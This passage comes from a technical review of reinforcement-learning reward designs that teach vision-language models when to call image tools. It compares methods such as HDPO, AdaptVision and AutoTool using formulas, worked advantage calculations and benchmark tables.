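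where $R_{\mathrm{proto}}$ is 1 for correctly formatted output and $R_{\mathrm{mut}}$ is 1 if the answer is correct, the model called at least one tool and no call caused an error. On a strong question, a correct answer after a successful call earns 1.7 and a correct direct answer earns 1.2. On an ordinary question, both earn 1.2. The weights therefore remove the incentive for needless calls but add no incentive to stop making them. The penalty starts only at the seventh call and applied to 0.15% of rollouts.

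The rule for strong questions counts successes but doesn't compare success rates. Suppose the model gets 8 of 16 answers right without tools. With tools available, it makes calls in 7 of 8 attempts, and 2 of those 7 are correct. The question counts as strong, although the model succeeded 29% of the time when it made calls and 50% without tools. Mao and colleagues argue that a model which can answer directly will do so at this stage, because no reward has yet favoured calls. The moderate crop rate after SFT gives their argument some support.

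With no bonus for tool use, calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising. With a bonus weight of 0.2 on every question, accuracy on V\* was 77.0%, the same as before reinforcement learning, compared with 85.9% for the full method. This version did worse than the full method on all nine benchmarks and made more pointless calls, such as displaying the unchanged image again. But it also lowered the weight on strong questions from 0.5 to 0.2, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of targeting the bonus from the effect of a larger bonus on those questions.

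The trained model seems to choose tools more by the type of task than by the individual question. It used the object finder on 72% of V\* questions, the text reader on 84% of questions in OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, and the counter on every question in a counting test. The original Qwen3-VL scored 81.9% on OCRBench, so on at least 66% of the questions, the trained model must have called the text reader where the original model could already answer.

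### Forcing and forbidding calls during training

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Look Less, Reason More*, measured the benefit again each time a question came up in training. They sampled 16 rollouts per question from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Instructions told the model to zoom in four of them and gave it no tool in another four. In the remaining eight, it could choose. The tool counted as necessary if the forced rollouts were more accurate than the forbidden ones, and a tie counted as unnecessary. The eight free rollouts then earned the following rewards:

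| Answer | Choice matches the label | Choice doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Wrong | −0.04 | −0.05 |

To encourage consistency, another term subtracts 0.1 times the variance, across the free rollouts, of the choice to zoom. But all eight receive the same deduction, so it can't favour one free rollout over another.

Matching the label changes the reward by at most 0.02, so on most questions correctness decides which rollouts score higher. But when every rollout is correct, the group forced to use the tool and the group forbidden from using it tie, and the tool is labelled unnecessary. Among rollouts free to choose, the 0.02 is then the only difference in reward between those that zoom and those that don't, and it favours answering directly.

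With only four runs with zooming and four without, the labels are even noisier than AdaTooler-V's. If the model answers a question correctly half the time either way, the question will still be labeled as needing the tool 36% of the time. These errors do less harm, though, because the question gets a new label each time it comes up.

Li and colleagues trained their model on the same questions as Pixel Reasoner, so the two models can be compared fairly. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the share of questions on which the model called the tool. MMStar tests general reasoning about images, while InfographicVQA tests understanding of infographics and gives partial credit.

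| Benchmark | After SFT only | Full method | Pixel Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 78.5 (9.4) | 85.9 (59.1) | 84.3 (80.7) |
| HR-Bench 4K | 66.6 (68.8) | 73.4 (20.1) | 72.6 (86.6) |
| HR-Bench 8K | 57.0 (65.3) | 66.6 (48.5) | 66.1 (87.4) |
| MMStar | 58.4 (39.3) | 64.3 (37.9) | 63.4 (47.1) |
| InfographicVQA | 73.9 (20.1) | 84.4 (14.6) | 83.9 (25.1) |
| Average | 66.9 (40.6) | 74.9 (36.0) | 74.1 (65.4) |

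The method raised the call rate to six times the SFT model's on V\*, where the targets are tiny, and lowered it on the other benchmarks. Its accuracy was slightly higher than Pixel Reasoner's, with far fewer calls.

It is uncertain how much less often the tool is called. When Zhao and colleagues ran Pixel Reasoner with its official settings, it called the tool on 75.9% of V\* questions, 51.8% of HR-Bench 4K and 41.4% of HR-Bench 8K. The last figure is lower than the supposedly more restrained model's 48.5%. These results also contradict the team's own summary, which puts Pixel Reasoner's call rate above 94%.

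A better test is to compare the model's accuracy when it chooses whether to zoom with its accuracy when it is told what to do. Li and colleagues' trained model averaged 72.5% when told to zoom on every question, 72.4% when told never to zoom, and 74.9% when free to choose. Free choice also gave the best score on all five benchmarks. If the model's calls had been unrelated to the questions, its accuracy with free choice should have fallen between the other two averages. Some of the advantage may come from practice, though, because the model trained on twice as many rollouts with free choice as with zooming required or forbidden.

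The team also tried fixed labels, which gave an average accuracy of 72.1% and a call rate of 46.9%. They conclude that labels made before training become outdated as the model improves. But their labels recorded whether the SFT model usually zoomed on a question, not whether zooming helped. The experiment shows that how often the SFT model zoomed is a poor basis for labels, but it didn't test a fixed measurement of benefit like ToolVision's.

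### Comparing rollouts that the model chose freely

Forced rollouts aren't strictly necessary. An ordinary group often includes some rollouts with a call and some without, and comparing those takes no extra sampling. Beacon's reward works this way, and so does one part of the reward for the CodeVision models in *Thinking with Programming Vision*. These models write code to process images, so they can use operations that nobody listed in advance, such as raising the contrast. The reward for such optional tools is

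$$r_{\mathrm{nec}} = \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{tool}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{no\,tool}}\right)$$

and applies only if at most one of the eight rollouts succeeds without an optional tool. Every correct rollout with an optional tool then receives it.

Suppose three of eight rollouts use an optional tool, and two of those three are correct, compared with one of the other five. The bonus for using the tool is 2/3 − 1/5 = 0.47 before weighting. With the paper's weight of 0.2, and leaving out the other parts of the reward, the two correct rollouts with the tool each have an advantage of +1.35, and the correct one without it has +1.17. Under a pure outcome reward, all three would have +1.29. If two of the five rollouts without the tool had been correct, there would have been no bonus.

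The bonus is therefore modest, and it reinforces an incentive that the outcome reward already provided. The team also added a flat bonus for every correct answer that used an optional tool, which made the reward less specific to questions where the tool helps. The comparison does not cover cropping or turning an image upright. The training data specify which questions require these operations, and the model earns credit for performing them correctly.

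CodeVision-7B scored 83.7% on V\*, up from 74.6% for the original Qwen2.5-VL. Without any of the rewards for choosing tools, it scored 78.5%, but those include the rewards for required tools as well as the necessity bonus, so the result doesn't isolate the bonus. Removing the penalties for extra turns, badly placed crops and needless rotations instead lowered the score further, to 71.2%, which is below the original model's.

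Comparing rollouts with and without the tool fails when the model is free to choose and always makes the same choice. If every rollout uses the tool, there is no tool-free accuracy to subtract. Beacon's reward has a similar weakness, because if the model never answers directly, every question appears to need code.

Zhao and colleagues reward direct answers instead of calls. Their "adaptiveness reward" applies if at least 6 of 12 rollouts on a question are correct and at least 3 are both correct and direct. Each correct direct answer then earns 1.1 and each correct answer after a call 0.9, apart from a reward for format. Calling pays only if

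$$0.9\,a_c > 1.1\,a_d$$

where $a_c$ and $a_d$ are the accuracies with and without a call. A call has to make success at least 22% more likely. If the model is right 80% of the time directly and 95% of the time with a call, the reward favours answering directly and giving up the 15 points. And a model that always calls never has three correct direct answers, so it never feels this pressure.

### Choosing the questions instead of the reward

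When Zhao and colleagues used the adaptiveness reward alone, tool use collapsed to fewer than 1% of rollouts within 24 of the 40 updates. Their full method, FaithTwI, therefore also changes which questions the model trains on. At each update, the current model answers candidate questions directly, once from the whole image and once from the image plus a correct crop. Training uses a question only if the crop raises accuracy by at least a set amount.

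The correct crop is available because the team generated the questions themselves. They used a program to find objects of at most 64×64 pixels in large images, then had a VLM write questions about them. Supplying the crop shows what the tool could offer to a model that aimed it perfectly. A learner with poor aim can thus keep practising on questions where its own calls still fail. The team trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL:

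| Training | Rollouts with a call, late in training | V\* | HR-Bench 8K | ZoomBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and adaptiveness reward | 88.8% | 90.1 | 77.3 | 56.8 |
| Selection only | 99.4% | 90.1 | 74.8 | 56.3 |
| Neither | 98.3% | 90.1 | 71.9 | 55.5 |
| Adaptiveness reward only | under 1% | 86.4 | 71.5 | 48.2 |

The three versions that kept calling the tool scored about the same on V\*, but on HR-Bench 8K both selection and the reward helped. The call rates were measured on the training questions, which selection limits to those where a closer look helps. The 88.8% rate therefore isn't evidence of overuse, or of restraint on easy questions.

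### Low accuracy as a sign of need

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Eye*, judge whether a question needs a tool only by how difficult it is. When their BEE models call an "implicit" tool, they generate tokens that imitate the tool's output, and no software processes the image. An implicit crop can't supply pixels that the model never received, but the question of when to use it is the same as for an ordinary crop.

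Their MC-Reward depends on $p$, the share of all rollouts on a question that are correct. If $p$ is below 2/3, the reward favours calling, and if it is above, the reward favours answering directly. The extra reward for a call has the form

$$\Omega(p) = r\cos(\pi p) + u$$

The cosine is −0.5 at $p = 2/3$, so the extra reward is zero there only if $u = r/2$. With that value, the extra reward falls smoothly from $1.5r$ when every rollout fails to $-0.5r$ when every rollout succeeds.

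A question's difficulty is a poor measure of whether a tool helps. Mao and colleagues object to a similar method because tools may not help with hard questions either. Another problem is that $p$ includes the rollouts that used a tool. If calls always succeed on a question and direct answers always fail, $p$ rises as the model learns to call the tool. Once more than two thirds of the rollouts call it, the MC-Reward starts to penalise the calls that made them correct. This penalty works against the separate reward for a correct answer, though that reward can still outweigh it.

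The team designed the MC-Reward after measuring how little an earlier version of their model gained from its calls. They define Net Tool Gain as

$$\mathrm{NTG} = \frac{|G| - |L|}{|C_{\mathrm{tool}}|}$$

where $C_{\mathrm{tool}}$ is the set of questions on which the model called a tool, $G$ is the set of gains among them and $L$ the set of harms. On a smaller version of MME-RealWorld, the result was 6.2%. For every 100 questions with a call, gains outnumbered harms by about six.

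Unlike the plain difference in accuracy, this measure improves when a model drops needless calls. But it does not penalize underuse. A model that calls the tool on one question in a thousand, and gains from that call, scores 100% no matter how many other questions it fails because it didn't call the tool.

With the MC-Reward, the 7-billion-parameter BEE scored 83.8% on V\* and the 8-billion-parameter version, built on Qwen3-VL, scored 90.6%. In the team's tests, the smaller model took 1.4 seconds per question, while DeepEyes took 8.8. Better choices alone don't explain that speed, because implicit tools also avoid encoding new images.

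### What it costs to keep up with the learner

A learner's needs change as it trains. In a repeat of the DeepEyes training by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so many questions that needed a call at the start no longer did at the end. The methods differ in whether they notice such changes and in how much extra sampling they need:

| Method | Model measured | Updated during training | Extra sampling |
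|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTooler-V | A 72-billion-parameter model | No | 16 runs per question, before training |
| ToolVision | The learner after SFT | No | 16 or 24 runs per question, before training |
| Li and colleagues | The current learner | Yes | 8 of 16 rollouts, which also serve as training |
| CodeVision, optional tools | The current learner | Yes | None |
| FaithTwI, selection | The current learner, given a correct crop | Yes | Direct answers with and without the crop |
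| BEE | The current learner, accuracy only | Yes | None |

Measuring the tool's benefit just once, before training, can still take a lot of compute. Running each of AdaTooler-V's 300,000 questions 16 times would take 4.8 million runs of a model ten times the size of the one being trained. ToolVision needed at least 518,000 runs for the questions it kept, almost three times the 184,000 rollouts in the reinforcement learning that followed. That training ended after 180 updates, before every question had been used once, so ToolVision's fixed labels were each used at most once and had little time to become outdated as the model changed.

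FaithTwI's selection checked 48,299 questions over 40 updates and kept 22.6% of them. Even with a single answer per condition, this requires nearly 97,000 extra answers, though they are short and use no tool calls. The selection also requires the location of the evidence for every question, which most datasets don't include.

Of these designs, the forced and forbidden rollouts of Li and colleagues best keep up with a model as it changes during training. They always include attempts with and without the tool, even if the model has come to call it every time or never, and each update uses a measurement of the current model. The method needs 16 rollouts per question, compared with Pixel Reasoner's 8. The extra rollouts also help as training data, since average accuracy fell from 74.9% to 73.7% when the team used them only for the label.

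Their weakness is that they measure how much the learner gains from the tool at its current skill. If the learner crops the wrong region, a question that only a well-placed crop would solve can be mistaken for one that doesn't need the tool. FaithTwI's selection avoids this, and the two approaches could be combined wherever the correct region is known.

The case for measuring the tool's benefit throughout training rests more on this reasoning than on results. None of these experiments trains the same model on the same questions twice, measuring the benefit once in one run and continually in the other. The published scores can't show which approach works better, because the methods also differ in their training data, their tools and, for ToolVision, the original model.

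## Can charging for each call teach restraint without losing accuracy?

Measuring how much the tool helps on each question takes extra rollouts, or extra runs before training. Training can avoid this measurement by slightly reducing the reward for each call, so that the model has to learn when a call helps enough to outweigh the penalty. However, the penalty has to stop needless calls without stopping useful ones.

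### One reward for two aims

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue that a charge works badly when it goes into the same reward as correctness. Such a reward has the form

$$R_i = R_i^{\mathrm{acc}} + \alpha R_i^{\mathrm{tool}}, \qquad R_i^{\mathrm{tool}} = \frac{1}{T_i + 1}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of calls in rollout $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the charge. (This tool reward comes from the team's own method and serves here as an example.)

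Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and that four rollouts cover every combination of a right or wrong answer and zero or three calls. A right answer earns a reward of 1.1 without calls and 1.025 with three, and a wrong answer earns 0.1 and 0.025. The mean reward is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.501. The right answer therefore gets an advantage of +1.07 without calls and +0.92 after three needless calls, so training reinforces both rollouts almost equally. A larger $\alpha$ would widen the gap, but at 1.33 a wrong answer without calls would earn as much as a right answer after three.

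The team's alternative, Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), scores accuracy and efficiency separately. The accuracy channel is ordinary GRPO with a reward for correctness and format. The efficiency channel compares each correct rollout only with the other correct ones:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{tool}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R_i^{\mathrm{tool}} - \mathrm{mean}_{\mathcal{Q}}(R^{\mathrm{tool}})}{\mathrm{std}_{\mathcal{Q}}(R^{\mathrm{tool}})} & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is correct and } |\mathcal{Q}| \ge 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

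Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of correct rollouts on the question. Each advantage goes into its own clipped objective, and training adds the two with weights of 1 and 0.15. Before clipping, this amounts to a total advantage of $A^{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.15\,A^{\mathrm{tool}}$. The same four rollouts then come out as follows:

| Rollout | Single reward: advantage | HDPO: accuracy | HDPO: efficiency | HDPO: total |
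|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no calls | +1.07 | +1 | +1 | +1.15 |
| Right, three calls | +0.92 | +1 | −1 | +0.85 |
| Wrong, no calls | −0.92 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, three calls | −1.07 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |

The gap between the two right answers doubles, from 0.15 to 0.30, but half of that increase comes from the larger weight. With $\alpha$ at 0.15, the single reward would give a gap of 0.22. The methods differ more clearly on the two wrong answers. HDPO treats them alike, while the single reward punishes the model more for a wrong answer after an inspection call than for one without a call, which discourages calls on hard questions.

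Yan and colleagues also expect HDPO to produce a natural curriculum in which the model learns accuracy first. They argue that few rollouts are correct early in training, so the efficiency channel is inactive. But they kept only training questions with both successes and failures in eight attempts, which weakens this effect. If a model gets a question right one time in eight, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least two correct ones 61% of the time, so the efficiency channel is active from the start on most questions.

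### Does correctness drown out a mild charge?

The argument against a single reward is that a mild charge has little effect when training divides by the standard deviation. Yan and colleagues expand the advantage for small $\alpha$ and find that the accuracy term dominates, while the effect of the charge shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$.

The derivation holds only if some rollouts are right and others wrong. If two rollouts answer a question directly, two answer after three calls, and all four are right, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.025, with a mean of 1.0625 and a standard deviation of 0.0375. Each direct answer then gets an advantage of +1, and each answer with calls gets −1. Normalizing cancels the weight, as it did the size of DeepEyes's bonus, so even a tiny charge produces the same advantages. Calls are also least likely to be needed on questions that every rollout gets right. HDPO applies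 its weight of 0.15 after normalizing, so its advantages here are only +0.15 and −0.15. It therefore discourages needless calls on the easiest questions much less than the single reward does.

Such groups may be rare at the start of training, since Yan and colleagues chose questions with mixed results, but they become common as the model improves. Once it answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all 16 rollouts are right in 44% of groups.

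On questions with mixed results, training still favors whichever kind of rollout earns more reward on average. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the tool reward adds 0.1 to a direct answer and 0.05 to an answer after one call, so training favors a call only if it raises accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. HDPO requires a similar or larger gain. If half the rollouts make one call, and answers are right 80% of the time with a call and 70% without, its two channels almost exactly cancel. A gain of 8 points over the same 70% would therefore be too small. Both designs set the required gain without regard to the question, whereas RA-GRPO, described in the next section, varies it by category of question.

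An earlier experiment shows that a small penalty can have a large effect. In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B each picture with a quarter of its pixels and let it request the whole original, but not a crop. Without a penalty, the model learned to request the original every time. When the team subtracted 0.1 from the reward for correct answers that used the original, the model stopped requesting it.

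Yang and colleagues blame lucky guesses, since the model can sometimes guess correctly from a blurred picture and the charge then favours guessing over calling the tool. Their choice of questions probably contributed. The original model had answered half of the 20,000 training questions correctly in all eight attempts at either size. On most of these, the charge would have been the main difference between rollouts, so it would have had its full effect.

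*Act Wisely* doesn't directly test its central claim, because its experiments compare HDPO with training that has no penalty for each call, not with training on a single reward that includes one.

### Did Metis learn to choose?

Yan and colleagues trained the model Metis with HDPO, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B. Its tools are Python code, text search and image search. Code can crop, rotate or enhance the picture, as an image-inspection tool does, but it can also calculate. The searches supply facts that aren't in the picture, such as the width of the chamber in the Tomb of Cyrus. Of the roughly 5,000 questions used in reinforcement learning, 36% were about searching.

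The reward includes no estimate of whether a question needs a tool, but the team had already filtered the SFT examples for that need. They dropped questions that Qwen3-VL-8B solved in all eight attempts without tools, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro reject solutions with pointless operations, such as rotating a picture that was already clear. They also mixed in examples of reasoning without tools.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the original model, a model trained with rewards only for accuracy, and models trained with three different weights on HDPO's efficiency channel. Metis is the model trained with a weight of 0.15. The CharXiv questions require reasoning about charts from scientific papers, and MathVista tests mathematics with pictures.

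| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy only | HDPO, 0.10 | HDPO, 0.15 | HDPO, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 86.4 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 91.1 | 87.4 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 78.9 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 74.6 | 79.2 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 46.3 | 51.0 | 52.7 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| MathVista | 76.3 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 77.2 |

Charging for calls lowered accuracy only on V\*, where two of the three weights, 0.10 and 0.20, led to slightly lower scores than training for accuracy alone. Metis's 2.4-point lead on V\* is about five questions. The other benchmarks give more consistent support for charging, although the gains over accuracy-only training are mostly between 1 and 3 points.

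In the same comparison, Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% with accuracy-only training to 2% with Metis. They interpret this as the model learning when to abstain, but it could also mean that the model has largely given up its tools, even when they would help. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because it can rise while tool use disappears, as it did when Kim and colleagues trained Mini-o3.

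Wang and colleagues, who built Beacon, measured a much higher call rate for Metis than Yan and colleagues did, which shows how much the rate depends on the questions and the instructions. Yan and colleagues' instructions tell the model to minimize unnecessary tool use, while Wang and colleagues adjusted each model's usual instructions to permit tools without requiring them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Metis called a tool in 33% of its answers to hard questions and 27% of its answers to easy ones. If hard and easy questions were equally common, the MCC would be about 0.06, barely better than calling at random.

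Having tools available also did not make Metis more accurate, although it scored 52.7% without them, compared with 49.8% for the original Qwen3-VL-8B. Part of the problem was its direct answers. Of the questions that Metis answered correctly without tools and answered directly again when tools were available, it got 17% wrong the second time.

On these benchmarks, then, Metis improved mainly at answering without tools, and whether it called a tool depended little on whether it needed one. That looks more like partly giving up tools than choosing well when to use them, although it lost almost no accuracy. Only one of the five benchmarks, HR-Bench 4K, tests tiny details in large pictures, so Metis may choose better on visual search than these averages suggest. Wang and colleagues confirmed its high scores on visual search, measuring 90.6% on V\* and 81.6% on HR-Bench 8K.

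The restraint also makes Metis's largest gain harder to explain. Its accuracy on WeMath, another test of mathematics with pictures, rose from 38.8% to 65.2%. Yan and colleagues credit the model's use of code for calculations, but the less often it calls its tools on such questions, the less of the gain code can explain.

### When the charge becomes a bonus

A model can also stop calling when the charge applies only to extra calls. In *S1-VL*, the 32-billion-parameter model for scientific images whose tool use collapsed during training, the original reward was

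$$R = 0.5\,r_{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\mathrm{con}} + 0.2\,r_{\mathrm{tool}}$$

The efficiency score $r_{\mathrm{tool}}$ gave full marks for either zero or one call, so it didn't penalize the first call. But the consistency score $r_{\mathrm{con}}$ made it easier for direct answers to score well. It was based on whether the reasoning supported the answer and, if the model had made a crop, whether the crop showed enough to answer the question. Direct answers only had to pass the first check.

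The corrected reward is

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\mathrm{con}} + 0.1\,r_{\mathrm{tool}} + 0.1\,r_{\mathrm{bonus}}$$

$$r_{\mathrm{tool}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n = 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\dfrac{(n-1)\pi}{7}\right) & 1 \le n \le 8 \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of calls and $r_{\mathrm{bonus}}$ is 1 if there is at least one. A wrong answer earns nothing. For a correct answer, the last two terms add 0.20 after one call, 0.16 after four and 0.10 after eight, but nothing without a call. Even eight calls therefore earn more than a direct answer if the consistency scores are equal. On a question that every rollout gets right, this reward pushes the model towards exactly one call, needed or not.

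S1-VL instead learns restraint from its SFT data. The developers removed image operations that had contributed nothing to a solution and kept the text as an example of answering directly. When they skipped this step, the SFT model made more needless calls. Its accuracy fell from 58.4% to 51.4% on medical images and from 42.5% to 34.7% on galaxy classification, but by only one point on HR-Bench 4K.

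The later reinforcement learning with the corrected reward raised the HR-Bench 4K score from 86.4% to 91.4%. Accuracy on medical images did not change, so the bonus for calling tools does not seem to have hurt performance there, even though needless operations had hurt it before.

### Starting small and buying detail

A charge for looking closer makes most sense when the first look is cheap. Yang and colleagues found that cutting the visual tokens by three quarters barely affected Qwen2.5-VL on general questions about photographs but hurt it badly on charts and small text. They kept the charge of 0.1 in VisionThink but made its direction depend on the group of rollouts:

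$$P = 0.1\left(\mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{direct}}\,\mathbb{1}[s < 0.2] + \mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{high}}\,\mathbb{1}[s \ge 0.2]\right), \qquad s = \frac{C_{\mathrm{direct}}}{C_{\mathrm{direct}} + C_{\mathrm{high}}}$$

$C_{\mathrm{direct}}$ is the number of correct answers from the small picture, and $C_{\mathrm{high}}$ is the number of correct answers after requesting the original. The reward is reduced by $P$ for direct answers when $s$ is below 0.2, and for requests when $s$ is 0.2 or higher.

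The team treats $s$ as the chance of answering correctly from the small picture, but $s$ also depends on how often the model answers without requesting the original. Suppose 3 of 16 rollouts answer directly, 13 request the original and all 16 are right. Then $s$ is 3/16, or 0.19, and the direct answers incur the charge even though all three are right. Because every rollout is right, the charge pushes the model at full strength towards unnecessary requests. Once a model requests the original more than 80% of the time, this rule can raise the rate further.

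Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaptVision* that the released VisionThink model used 99% as many visual tokens as the original Qwen2.5-VL did with full-size pictures. A model they trained with VisionThink's public code used 52%. The flaw in $s$ could explain the high figure, but the difference between two runs of the same method suggests that the outcome is unstable either way.

AdaptVision also starts with a quarter of the pixels, but the one call it allows per question retrieves a crop of the original image instead of the whole image. A correct answer after a call always loses 0.1, and a correct direct answer also loses 0.1 when $s$ is below 0.2. The two penalties then cancel, so a rare but reliable direct answer is no longer at a disadvantage.

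The charge has a counterweight in a reward for good crops:

$$R_{\mathrm{tool}} = R_{\mathrm{crop}} - 2\,R_{\mathrm{area}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{crop}}$ is 1 if GPT-4o judges that the crop shows something relevant to the question. $R_{\mathrm{area}}$ applies when the answer and the crop are both good, and depends on how much larger the box is than the average for such rollouts. A box 50% larger than average loses the whole crop reward, and one at least twice the average gets −1. This favors smaller boxes, which saves tokens, but Helm and Gurevych found generous boxes most accurate.

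Like HDPO, AdaptVision normalizes its two rewards separately. It then adds 0.3 times the crop advantage to the tokens of a call or a direct answer, but not to the tokens of an answer that follows a crop. Suppose that two rollouts call with equally good crops, two answer directly, and all four answers are correct. If a direct answer's crop reward is zero, the call tokens get a total advantage of −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, and the direct answers get +0.7. The penalty still discourages calls in this example, but less than it would without the crop term.

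Training needed both the charges and the crop reward. Without the charges, the model soon called the tool excessively, and without the crop reward, it stopped calling after 10 updates. Even with both, under ordinary GRPO the call rate first fell almost to zero and then, after about 20 updates, rose until the model called the tool on every question. Normalizing the rewards separately, and averaging the training loss separately over the tokens before and after the crop, prevented this. AdaptVision then called more often on the hard training questions and less often on the easy ones.

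The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first two columns give visual tokens and accuracy as percentages of the original model's values with full-size pictures, averaged over nine benchmarks.

| Model | Visual tokens | Relative accuracy | ChartQA | OCRBench | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full size | 100 | 100 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 46.3 |
| Original, quarter of the pixels | 25 | 92.1 | 62.9 | 68.8 | 43.1 |
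| VisionThink, retrained | 52 | 95.8 | 73.6 | 76.8 | 42.5 |
| AdaptVision with ordinary GRPO | 57 | 96.7 | 73.7 | 75.9 | 44.2 |
| AdaptVision | 33 | 97.9 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 42.3 |

AdaptVision recovered most of the accuracy lost on charts while using a third of the tokens. It also called the tool often on MathVerse, a test of geometry and other mathematics, but those calls seem not to have helped, because it scored lower than the untrained model did from the small picture alone.

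The 97.9% average somewhat overstates what crops can recover, because it compares AdaptVision with the original, untrained model. AdaptVision scored 64.8% on MM-Vet, above the original's 61.6%, but a version of VisionThink trained with full-size pictures reached 67.5%. Some of AdaptVision's gain there probably comes from training rather than its crops.

### Holding two modes in balance

Instead of fixing a price, training can adjust it to keep both kinds of rollout common. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, do this in AutoTool, which starts each response with a marker for "tool on" or "tool off". After "tool on", the model is supposed to zoom, and after "tool off" it answers directly. The reward is

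$$R = R_{\mathrm{acc}} + R_{\mathrm{format}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{mode}}\,R_{\mathrm{tool}}$$

A correct answer earns 0.8 for accuracy, and a format error costs 0.2. $R_{\mathrm{tool}}$ is 1 for a correct answer that follows its mode, −0.5 for a wrong answer after a call and 0 otherwise. If $F$ is the share of rollouts in the whole batch that choose "tool on", the coefficients are

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{on}} = 1.2 + 0.5 - F, \qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{off}} = 1.2 - 0.5 + F$$

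With correct format, the possible rewards are:

| Share with tool on | Right after a zoom | Right directly | Wrong after a zoom | Wrong directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 | 1.7 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.3 | −0.45 | 0 |

Suppose direct answers to a question are right 80% of the time. When only 20% of rollouts choose the tool, training still reinforces zooming even if it is right just 70% of the time, so the model keeps practising with the tool. When 50% of rollouts choose it, zooming has to be right about 85% of the time to be reinforced. The adjustment is the same for every question in the batch, so it controls how many calls the model makes overall, while the difference in accuracy between zooming and answering directly determines which questions it zooms in on.

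After 60 of the 80 updates, AutoTool fixes both coefficients at 1.2 and lets the model choose freely. From then on, it penalizes a call only if the answer is wrong. If a question is easy enough that both modes always succeed, both earn 2.0 and nothing discourages a needless zoom.

The team compared this schedule with other ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model that always zooms is DeepEyes. Accuracy is in per cent:

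| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only reasoning | 85.3 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| Always zooming | 87.4 | 74.9 | 71.5 |
| Two modes, no balancing | 84.3 | 74.1 | 70.9 |
| Two modes, balancing throughout | 89.0 | 75.8 | 73.3 |
| Two modes, balancing for 60 updates | 90.1 | 76.9 | 74.0 |

Without balancing, the model soon favoured "tool off" and did about as well as the one that reasoned only in text. With balancing, it beat DeepEyes on all three benchmarks, though its lead on V\* was only about five questions. The explicit markers mattered little. A version without them scored 89.5% on V\*, as did a version without the penalty for failed calls.

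The base coefficient of 1.2 can vary considerably, but setting it to zero lowered accuracy on V\* to 84.3%, and the model often announced "tool on" and then reasoned in text without making a valid call. The formula can reward this behavior. If 30% of rollouts choose "tool on", $\lambda_{\mathrm{off}}$ is −0.2 and a correct direct answer earns 0.6. A correct answer that announces the tool but never calls it has an $R_{\mathrm{tool}}$ of 0 and earns the full 0.8. With a base of 5, the model collapsed to "tool off" and scored 83.8%. The adjustment of at most 0.5 was probably too small relative to that base to keep the modes in balance.

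AutoTool also took 25 to 29% less time than DeepEyes on V\*, 34 to 38% less on HR-Bench and 36 to 45% less on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. Accuracy on POPE rose from 86.0% to 88.9%. The model chose "tool on" more often on V\* and HR-Bench than on POPE, where objects are larger, so it adapted at least to the kind of picture.

It is less clear whether the method works for smaller models. Ma, Zhao and colleagues list results for a 3-billion-parameter AutoTool, but its scores on V\*, HR-Bench and POPE are identical to the 7-billion-parameter model's in every category, almost certainly because of a copying error.

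There is also little evidence about how well AutoTool decides which questions need the tool. On each of three benchmarks, its answers were wrong more often when it chose "tool on" than when it chose "tool off", in one case 8.4% of the time against 1.6%. The team attributes this to the model using the tool on harder questions, but the same pattern would appear if zooming caused some of the errors. Running the "tool on" questions again with the tool forbidden would show how much each factor contributes.

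## Can a single call be given credit for what it contributed?

The penalties in the previous section depend on how many calls a rollout makes, and question-level bonuses depend on whether a question usually needs the tool. Neither can distinguish a useful call from a useless one in the same rollout.

An outcome reward can't credit a single call for what it contributed, because it gives every token the model writes in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose the model has to read a shop's telephone number, and one rollout in four gets it right. In that rollout, the model crops a blank wall, then crops the sign and reads the number. Both crops get an advantage of +1.73. In another rollout, the model crops the sign correctly but swaps two digits in its answer. That crop gets −0.58, the same as a crop of the wrong shop in another failed rollout.

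Both errors are common. *When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the calls of a Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had learned to use a crop tool through SFT alone. On V\*, 11.8% of its calls were useful, by two tests described below. An outcome reward would reinforce the calls in correct rollouts, but only 12.8% of those were useful. Only 40% of all calls were in correct rollouts, so more than half of the useful calls were in rollouts that ended with a wrong answer.

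### Answering now, the real crop and a random crop

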